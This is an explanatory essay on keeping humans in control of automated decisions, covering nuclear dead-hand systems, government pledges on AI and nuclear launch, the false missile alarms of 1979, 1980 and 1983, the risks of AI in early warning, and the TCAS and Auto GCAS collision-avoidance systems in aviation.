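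Perimeter therefore transferred authority automatically, but people still had to turn it on and fire. Yarynich said that Soviet planners considered a version with no one in the bunker and rejected it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise describes a system that handed authority to a lower-level official. But the officers could have exercised little judgment, because they would have had no superior to ask and little evidence beyond the system's own readings and the silence from Moscow. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation. Whether Russia has since made it more automatic is not publicly known.

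Yarynich argued that the system gained time, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway could wait to see whether a warning was false. The same reasoning has attracted some Americans. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want a dead hand for the United States. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion among arms control specialists, holds that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States doesn't. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against using AI for automated retaliation anywhere, because of the risk. A country with well-hidden submarines and a secure way to reach them can already wait to check a warning, so an automatic launcher would gain it little and add a new way to start a war by accident.

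### What governments have promised

In Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it U.S. policy that AI efforts "should not compromise" certain safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes this wording.

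This principle is a statement of policy and uses "should", whereas a prohibition would use "shall". It also covers only the execution of a decision, not the information the president bases it on. An AI system that gave the president a false warning of incoming missiles would not breach the principle, as long as people carried out the launch order.

The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review committed the executive branch to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration repeated those two verbs in a May 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither document specifies what a human in the loop has to do when "informing" a president, so an officer who reads an AI summary aloud might qualify.

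On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." It was the two countries' first such joint statement, and it defines no terms and includes no means of verification. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it a good place to start and said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

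Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar commitments. Russia's 2026 report to the treaty conference says that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. This wording is vaguer than a promise that a person must approve every launch and would be compatible with Perimeter.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025. As Kimball quotes it, the resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which command systems that include AI stay "subject to human control and oversight" and do not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." Such resolutions do not bind states. The 2026 treaty conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

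The United States and China continued to discuss AI during 2026, though few details were published. In May, President Trump said he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails" for AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In September, the two agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

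Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would extend well beyond nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control.

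Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a joint declaration that day (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI, and they set no date for the dialogue (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). So the 2024 sentence remains the clearest joint text on AI and nuclear launch that both Washington and Beijing have published.

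### Could automation make nuclear threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government might gain from breaking these promises. Nuclear threats are usually poor tools of coercion. The target suspects a bluff, because carrying out the threat against another nuclear power would invite destruction in return, and because there is a strong norm against using the weapons at all. If a computer will launch automatically when the target crosses a line, the leader's later reluctance no longer matters, and the threat becomes easier to believe.

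Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but this kind of system could also support aggression. In the experiment that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, members of the British parliament and the public read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

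A small change in a government's estimate of the chance of nuclear attack could decide whether a threat works. Suppose the government considers an attack 100 times as bad as abandoning Estonia. It should abandon Estonia once it puts the chance of attack above 1 percent. A threat therefore fails if the government puts that chance at 0.5 percent, but succeeds if automation raises the estimate to 2 percent, even though the government still thinks an attack very unlikely.

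The evidence that automated threats are more credible is stronger than the evidence that they get results. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the academic paper behind the article, reports that in a second study, designed as a harder test, the difference in effectiveness was in the same direction but not statistically significant. It also reports that explicit nuclear threats, especially automated ones, have drawbacks for the country that makes them. The findings come from people answering a survey about Estonia, whereas a cabinet in a crisis would be talking to allies and hearing from intelligence officers about whether the machine exists.

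A threat to launch automatically works only if the target believes that the leader cannot switch the system off. Proving that software has no hidden override is much harder than displaying a missile at a parade. Removing the override would mean accepting that a sensor fault or a misread border clash could destroy the leader's own country.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders probably would not accept this, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to hand over such a decision. In China, for example, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch. Leaders' reluctance is a good reason to expect full automation to be rare, but it is weaker protection against a leader who automates a threat for a few weeks during a war and expects never to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz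 argue that governments may be tempted by such systems, though they call them incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them.

### Turning the promise into engineering

Several proposals from 2026 describe what human control would require in practice. In July, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called for "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that block any step toward nuclear use until a person approves it. Under this proposal, AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Software would not choose targets for nuclear war plans or pick new ones during a conflict. States would also give up plans for prompt retaliation and regularly report their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of experts. In September, Kimball added independent audits.

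These measures address different weaknesses. Physical separation would stop a software error from launching a missile, but a false warning could still reach the president through a human officer. The limit on target selection would keep algorithms from determining the strike options presented to the president. Only the move away from prompt retaliation would give the president more time, and it would help whether the mistake came from AI, an old radar or a tired analyst.

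Verification is the main obstacle to a treaty. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether its command center's software ranks targets, and no nuclear power will let a rival inspect that software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) nonetheless looks to cooperative agreements between states to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

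A government can also begin on its own with a fail-safe review, which is an independent, periodic examination of everything that might lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends new reviews that cover AI, including in intelligence analysis and other systems outside the formal launch chain. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI. A useful review would trace each item on the president's screen back to the sensor or software that produced it, and find out which items a separate source could confirm within the minutes available.

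## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

During real alarms, officers have had only minutes to check warnings against separate sources. American screens showed a nonexistent Soviet attack in November 1979 and June 1980, and Soviet screens showed a nonexistent American attack in September 1983. Each time, people correctly judged that the warning was false.

During the American alarms, the main warning center was that of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. Its computers combined data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that some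 sensors also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's picture of a submarine attack with what the satellites and coastal radars were detecting.

### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed Soviet missiles, 1,400 of them according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. NORAD had been testing its computers with a simulated attack, and the simulation had entered the live warning display. Nobody fully established how this happened, and the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes NORAD's commander as admitting that the precise failure "could not be replicated."

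The computers automatically passed the same picture to the other command posts, so the agreement between their screens was not independent confirmation of an attack. The picture also did not look like a glitch. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it had the signature of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and silos, as a good exercise should.

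Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the other evidence in a top-secret report to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both systems were working. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds. A Pentagon operations officer called a threat assessment conference, a call among senior commanders one step below the conference that includes the president. Its members rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment.

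By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright says bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) describes bomber and missile forces on full alert. Brown's report is probably the better evidence, since he wrote it within two weeks with access to the records, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

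Brown told Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data twice in two days. According to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980), one general was monitoring the first test and another was supervising the second. In the first case, a new radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and staff recognized the error at once. NORAD eventually moved its testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

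### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed normal, and it had no display of the messages it was sending.

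*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the main incident from declassified records. The incident began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980.

| Minutes after the first reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
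| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's screen has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a routine conference |
| 24 | The same officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
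| 29 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, and the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack and differed between posts. Yet the alert lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater say the late threat assessment conference was held to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. Podvig finds this too generous, since NORAD had already called the information false and the conference set off new military steps. The officers' checklists apparently had no procedure for a display that nobody trusted, and the officers did not improvise one.

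Three days later NORAD tried to reproduce the fault by running the same equipment in the same configuration, and succeeded. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, even though the system's errors were well known by then. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, but SAC kept its alert going until minute 17.

One secondhand account suggests that the doubts in the command posts were slow to reach the White House. The former defense secretary Robert Gates wrote in a memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him about a call at three in the morning. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, reported 250 Soviet missiles and then, in a second call, 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.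 The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour of the call better.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war at all, because many steps remained between starting an engine and attacking. GAO (1985) told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Starting the engines was reversible, and bombers had a reason to prepare early because they might have only minutes to escape. But SAC's instructions had called for that step on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before taking it. NORAD also changed the format of its line checks, began displaying its outgoing messages, and added a program to verify that each one matched the data behind it.

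### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from the Soviet Union's satellites. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had joined the warning system that year, were supposed to extend this to 30.

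A siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability marked "highest". The system then reported four more launches. Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that his instructions were to base the decision on the computer's readings. Instead, he phoned army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes without an explosion, it was clear that his report had been right.

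Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites were new, and the alert had passed nearly 30 automatic checks so easily that he was suspicious. Other operators watching for American missiles had detected none. However, the lack of ground radar detections was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, perhaps halfway through its flight. Petrov was never certain, and thought the odds had been about 50-50.

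Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected light out of its sensors. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. As more clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep another satellite over the Atlantic to view the same fields from a very different angle.

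### What a second sensor is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows why the officers were right to look for other evidence. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an attack has a chance of 1 in 100,000 on a given day, and a sensor that never misses an attack gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In 100,000 days there will be about one attack and 100 false alarms. One alarm therefore means about a 1 percent chance of attack. In symbols, if *p* is the daily chance of attack and *f* the daily chance of a false alarm:

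P(attack, given an alarm) = p / [p + f(1 − p)]

If a second sensor of the same quality is added and its false alarms are independent of the first's, both will give false alarms on the same day only once in a million days. Over ten million days there would be about 100 attacks and 10 double false alarms, so two alarms would mean about a 91 percent chance of attack. But if the same faults trigger both sensors, every false alarm is a double one, and two alarms still mean only about a 1 percent chance of attack.

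Even a small overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, 100,000 days will include one attack and about 10 double false alarms, so the chance that a double alarm is a real attack is only about 9 percent.

In 1979 the alarms at four command posts had a single cause, and so did the five launch warnings in 1983. The American officers were helped by an independent sensor that detected no attack. If a second sensor misses one real attack in 100, a negative reading from it lowers the chance of attack from 1 percent to about 1 in 10,000.

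The starting probability matters as much as the sensors. In a crisis where the chance of attack was 1 in 1,000 per day, a single alarm would raise the probability of a real attack to 50 percent. This is why Wright gives some of the credit in 1979 to the low tension between the superpowers, weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In the hypothetical crisis, the probability would fall to about 1 percent if a second sensor detected nothing.

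Officers could have lost this reassurance by coincidence. On March 15, 1980, nine days after the second test-data error, the Soviet Union launched four real missiles in a submarine exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. If the two events had happened together, officers would have seen a false attack on one display and real launches on another.

The duty officers also had far more practice with odd readings than most overseers get with rare events. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine warning conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, plus 147 about possible threats to North America. It also helped that the officers knew the sequence in which a real attack would show up on the satellites and radars.

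The false warnings ended safely, but they left little time for checking. Officers took nearly six minutes to formally reject the 1979 warning. In an attack from a nearby submarine, the president would have to order any launch of the silo missiles within about five minutes. The officers had doubts within a minute, but these would have helped the president only if someone had passed them on before the formal rejection.

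### What Petrov's success can prove

Petrov's story shows that a human in the loop can stop a machine's mistake, but not how often one will. Even if only one officer in five would have rejected the alarm, there was a 20 percent chance that the officer on duty would be one who did. Petrov believed that another officer might well have reported an attack, and told the BBC, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." He had a civilian education, while the rest of the team were professional soldiers trained to follow orders.

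The reasoning was also not dependable in general. The rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would not have identified the 1979 alarm as false, because that alarm showed a full-scale attack. The rule could also have led an officer to dismiss a real strike by a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders. An officer who rejected every warning would have been right in all three years but would also have dismissed a real attack. To learn how reliable officers are, a government would have to give many of them realistic surprise tests, some with simulated attacks that they should report.

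War might not have followed even if Petrov had chosen differently. The warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and there were several command centers between the bunker and any decision to launch. Soviet planning relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov did well under great pressure, but the other safeguards gave the Soviet Union more room for error than people commonly assume.

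Podvig concludes from the June 1980 alarms that having a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the design of the command system and the assumptions behind it matter more. If planners assume an attack could come at any minute, they write checklists that favor immediate action, and officers trained on those checklists tend to share the assumption.

### AI in early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will give leaders more time to decide. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a January 2025 debate in which Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued for using AI to classify objects and work out flight paths faster than staff can. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees a possible use for AI in resolving conflicting signals more quickly.

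AI might also reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the U.S. Space Force in 2024 to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare a heat signal with those of past launches, or detect readings that suggest a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

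Officers have about three minutes for their first assessment of a launch, so AI could save at most three minutes at that stage. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that checking the AI could use up whatever time it saves. A system with an excellent average record may still make a rare mistake, possibly one that no person would make, and its reasoning may be hard to follow. If the AI answers in ten seconds but officers need four minutes to verify the answer, the president loses about a minute. If officers skipped the check, the AI's rare mistake would reach the president unexamined.

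In the same debate as Mineiro, Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, objected that there is no training data for nuclear war. A system might perform well for years in peacetime, lead its users to stop questioning it, and then fail in its first real crisis. The objection is weaker for the narrower task of recognizing a missile, because satellites have recorded many test launches. But as Agahi notes, deciding whether a launch is a threat also requires understanding the political and military situation.

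Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have accepted the simulated attack of 1979 as real, because a realistic exercise includes the readings a real attack would produce. But the false data had not replaced the direct feeds from the satellites and radars, which still showed no attack. An AI connected to those feeds might have noticed the conflict as quickly as the officers did, but one that received only NORAD's processed data could not have discovered it.

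Lin notes that a leader at the end of the chain who receives only an AI's recommendation is technically in the loop but has no other information to go on. Podvig imagines officers in an alarm like those of 1980 looking at an AI-generated assessment instead of a row of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not help them if NORAD's staff did not know how the AI had produced the assessment.

If a single model interprets both satellite and radar data, one error can also trigger both alarms. In the arithmetic above, a shared error would reduce the probability that a double alarm signals a real attack from 91 percent to 1 percent, while the officers might still believe they had two independent confirmations. Using two models would not fully solve this if both were trained on the same past launches and neither on the reflection that caused the Soviet computer's false alarm.

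Lin considers AI less risky where mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against facts, and the rest of the system works without AI. Looking for faulty equipment between alarms meets these conditions fairly well. Filtering out false tracks during an alarm is riskier, since an error could hide a real missile. Some of the work does not need AI, such as NORAD's check that outgoing messages matched their data.

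These cases are a reason to keep the direct sensor displays when AI is added to warning systems. In 1979, officers at SAC could doubt the reported attack within a minute because satellite data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. They would lose that check if a modernized system sent everything through one model, even if the model made fewer mistakes than the old computers.

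## Collision avoidance in aircraft: when the machine's order comes first

The officers who rejected the false missile warnings had a few minutes to compare sensors. Airline pilots on a collision course have less than a minute, and a fighter pilot diving at the ground may have less than a second. In these two emergencies, aviation authorities have given a machine priority over a person. Instructions from an airliner's collision avoidance system take precedence over the air traffic controller's, and some fighters can take control from their pilots.

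### How TCAS works

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart by radar and radio. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board each aircraft that steps in when this fails. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that Congress required TCAS after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. By 1990 every American airliner with more than 30 seats had it.

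Aircraft carry transponders, radios that reply automatically to signals from ground radar. TCAS sends similar signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply shows how far away the other aircraft is, and the reply itself contains its altitude. From a series of replies, the computer works out how fast the gap is closing and how long the two aircraft have:

time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed

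Two jets flying at 465 knots on paths that cross at right angles close at about 660 knots, or 0.18 nautical miles per second. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives a traffic alert 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are about 9 nautical miles apart. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not turn or climb yet, because the display is not precise enough to steer by.

At 35 seconds, when the jets are a little over 6 miles apart, TCAS orders the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. According to FAA training slides, the computer looks for a direction that will leave 300 to 700 feet of vertical distance, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It gives no order if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

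TCAS's designers assumed that pilots would respond at once, reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, and tell the controller afterwards. At that rate, 25 feet per second, a crew that needs 5 of the 35 seconds to respond can still move about 750 feet, but only about 375 feet if it first spends 15 seconds discussing the order. If the first order isn't working, TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

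### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet.

The Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone while a colleague rested. The controller also had to guide a late Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen, which meant repeatedly walking to a second screen ten feet away. Technicians had switched off the display that warned of conflicts, and the telephones were out of service. A German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call Zurich but could not get through.

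The table follows the reconstruction by Germany's accident investigation agency in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), with some details from the FAA's case study.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb; the pilot begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent | |
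| 29 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 19 | | | Gives the Tupolev the wrong position for the 757 |
| 13 | | Reports its TCAS descent by radio | Busy with the Airbus |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller's first message took nearly eight seconds. Before it ended, the instructor in command of the Tupolev had told the pilot at the controls to descend, so the nose was already dropping when TCAS ordered a climb. The copilot pointed out the TCAS order. "He is guiding us down," the instructor replied, meaning the controller. The pilot briefly eased back on the controls, then pushed forward again when the controller repeated his order. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right. According to Flight International, it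 was at about 10 o'clock, to the left. The error could have made the crew think there was a third aircraft.

The 757's captain followed the TCAS order to descend, but took about 14 seconds to reach the descent rate the designers expected within five. The copilot had just gone to the lavatory. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Either order would probably have worked on its own. The collision happened about 1,100 feet below the altitude at which both had been cruising, so if either aircraft had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it.

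### Why TCAS outranks the controller

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS had told them to climb. It also blamed the Swiss air traffic company, whose managers had for years tolerated leaving only one controller on duty at night. Johnson (2004) adds in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* that the investigators paid too little attention to the inadequately prepared maintenance work that left the controller without his warning display and telephones.

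The rules on TCAS were the other underlying cause. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. According to *Überlingen* (2026), an article on the aviation website MiGFlug, another part of the manual forbade maneuvers against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller came first. The 757's operator, by contrast, had clear instructions based on FAA guidance. According to the FAA case study, each crew did what it had been trained to do.

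A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had already exposed the problem. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending even though TCAS ordered them to climb, while the other aircraft, a DC-10, was following a TCAS order to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people on board.

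In October 2002, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international flight rules, to give TCAS priority over controllers. Japan had made a similar request that summer. According to MiGFlug, ICAO made the change in November 2003.

A rule that always put the controller first would also have prevented the Überlingen collision, because the 757 would have stayed level. But the rule would not help when the controller had not noticed the danger, and it would be harmful when the controller had mixed up two flights. A controller can also address only one crew at a time, while TCAS can give both crews opposite orders in the same second. The BFU ranks TCAS first mainly because it gives an order only when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft separated.

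Pilots may still refuse TCAS orders. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, ranks these orders above everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond takes on the responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

TCAS itself had a weakness at Überlingen. It kept ordering the 757 to descend while the Tupolev was descending beside it, when reversing the order could have saved both. Its designers had assumed that crews would not fly against their orders. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists flaws in the reversal logic among the reasons for a new version of the software. Another reason was that some pilots did the opposite of what the spoken order "adjust vertical speed" meant, so the new version says "level off" instead. The case for obeying TCAS therefore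 depends partly on engineers continuing to study how pilots respond to it.

### Auto GCAS: a fighter that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out because a hard turn drained blood from the brain, or may be awake but disoriented or concentrating on a target. Air Force Magazine reports that such crashes caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

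Engineers first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed collision avoidance work at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots cannot respond to warnings, and the systems often sounded too early, so annoyed pilots ignored them or switched them off.

In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The system constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to pull up now and compares it with the highest ground ahead. When the path is about to meet the ground, the system warns the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to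 the pilot.

To decide when Auto GCAS should intervene, its designers had pilots dive at the ground from many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer to impact than about 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS intervenes only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot in control would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts a deliberate maneuver. By that point it is also too late for an unaided pilot to recover, so the system isn't taking over a decision the pilot could still have made well.

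Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, watching from another F-16, repeatedly called "Two recover" over the radio but could not move the student's controls. With less than four seconds to impact, Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, rolled it upright and put it into a climb.

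The Air Force gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's work, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system can't prevent any if pilots distrust it and switch it off. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* evaluates a related system for light aircraft on similar measures: "protection" (the crashes the system prevents) and "nuisance" (its inappropriate interventions).

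According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, the final test flight went low through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to see whether the system would pull up needlessly, and also repeated dives typical of past crashes. Shapiro counts 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If the true failure rate had been 1 in 557, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in that many pull-ups. The tests are therefore good evidence that the system fails in fewer than about 0.2 percent of dives like those tested, but weaker evidence about situations the testers did not try.

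Pilots can override or disable Auto GCAS, and a conscious pilot can pull harder than the system does. One pilot who did this recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. Even so, in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Joseph Lyons, who studied pilots' trust in the system, recalled that they "did not really like" it at first.

At the latest count, Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these figures when announcing that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop Auto GCAS and has an interest in a high number, but the count may be too low, because the F-16 figure hasn't changed since 2022. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness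 and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives the same 12 F-16s as of that year, along with three F-22s, which use a simpler version. The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

### Advising and acting

TCAS in its basic form gives an order for the pilot to carry out, while Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself, mainly because a fighter pilot has less time to act. An airline pilot is normally awake and has about 35 seconds, which is enough to follow a simple order or to refuse it if there is a mountain in the way, but a fighter pilot with half a second left cannot do either.

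A pilot who flies a TCAS order is formally a human in the loop, but the rules don't require the pilot to judge whether the order is wise. People made most of that judgment in advance, when they designed the software, tested it and wrote the rule. On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can fly the TCAS order while the pilots watch, ready to disconnect it. This puts the pilots on the loop and avoids delays like the 757 captain's 14 seconds.

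Giving these machines priority is reasonable because each deals with one narrow danger that engineers can measure. TCAS needs little more than distances and altitudes, and Auto GCAS compares a flight path with a map. Investigators can also count the accidents. Shapiro recounts that the Air Force shelved Auto GCAS in the 1990s because of a faulty analysis. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Including them showed that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all.

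The response is also simple and usually safe. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet does an airliner little harm, and a fighter that pulls out of a dive usually climbs into empty air, whereas a mistaken missile launch cannot be harmless.

An automatic system will sometimes act when it shouldn't, at a moment when nobody has time to check it. Automation that relied on a faulty sensor contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. With Auto GCAS, needless pull-ups are rare and brief, and the pilot can override them, while the crashes it prevents are nearly always fatal. Suppose a system made 100 needless pull-ups for every life it saved, and one in 5,000 of these killed the pilot. It would still save 50 lives for each one it took. But if the needless pull-ups led three in ten pilots to switch it off, about 15 of those 50 lives would be lost, far more than the one lost to a needless pull-up.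 This risk of losing pilots' trust is why the designers worked so hard to avoid needless pull-ups.

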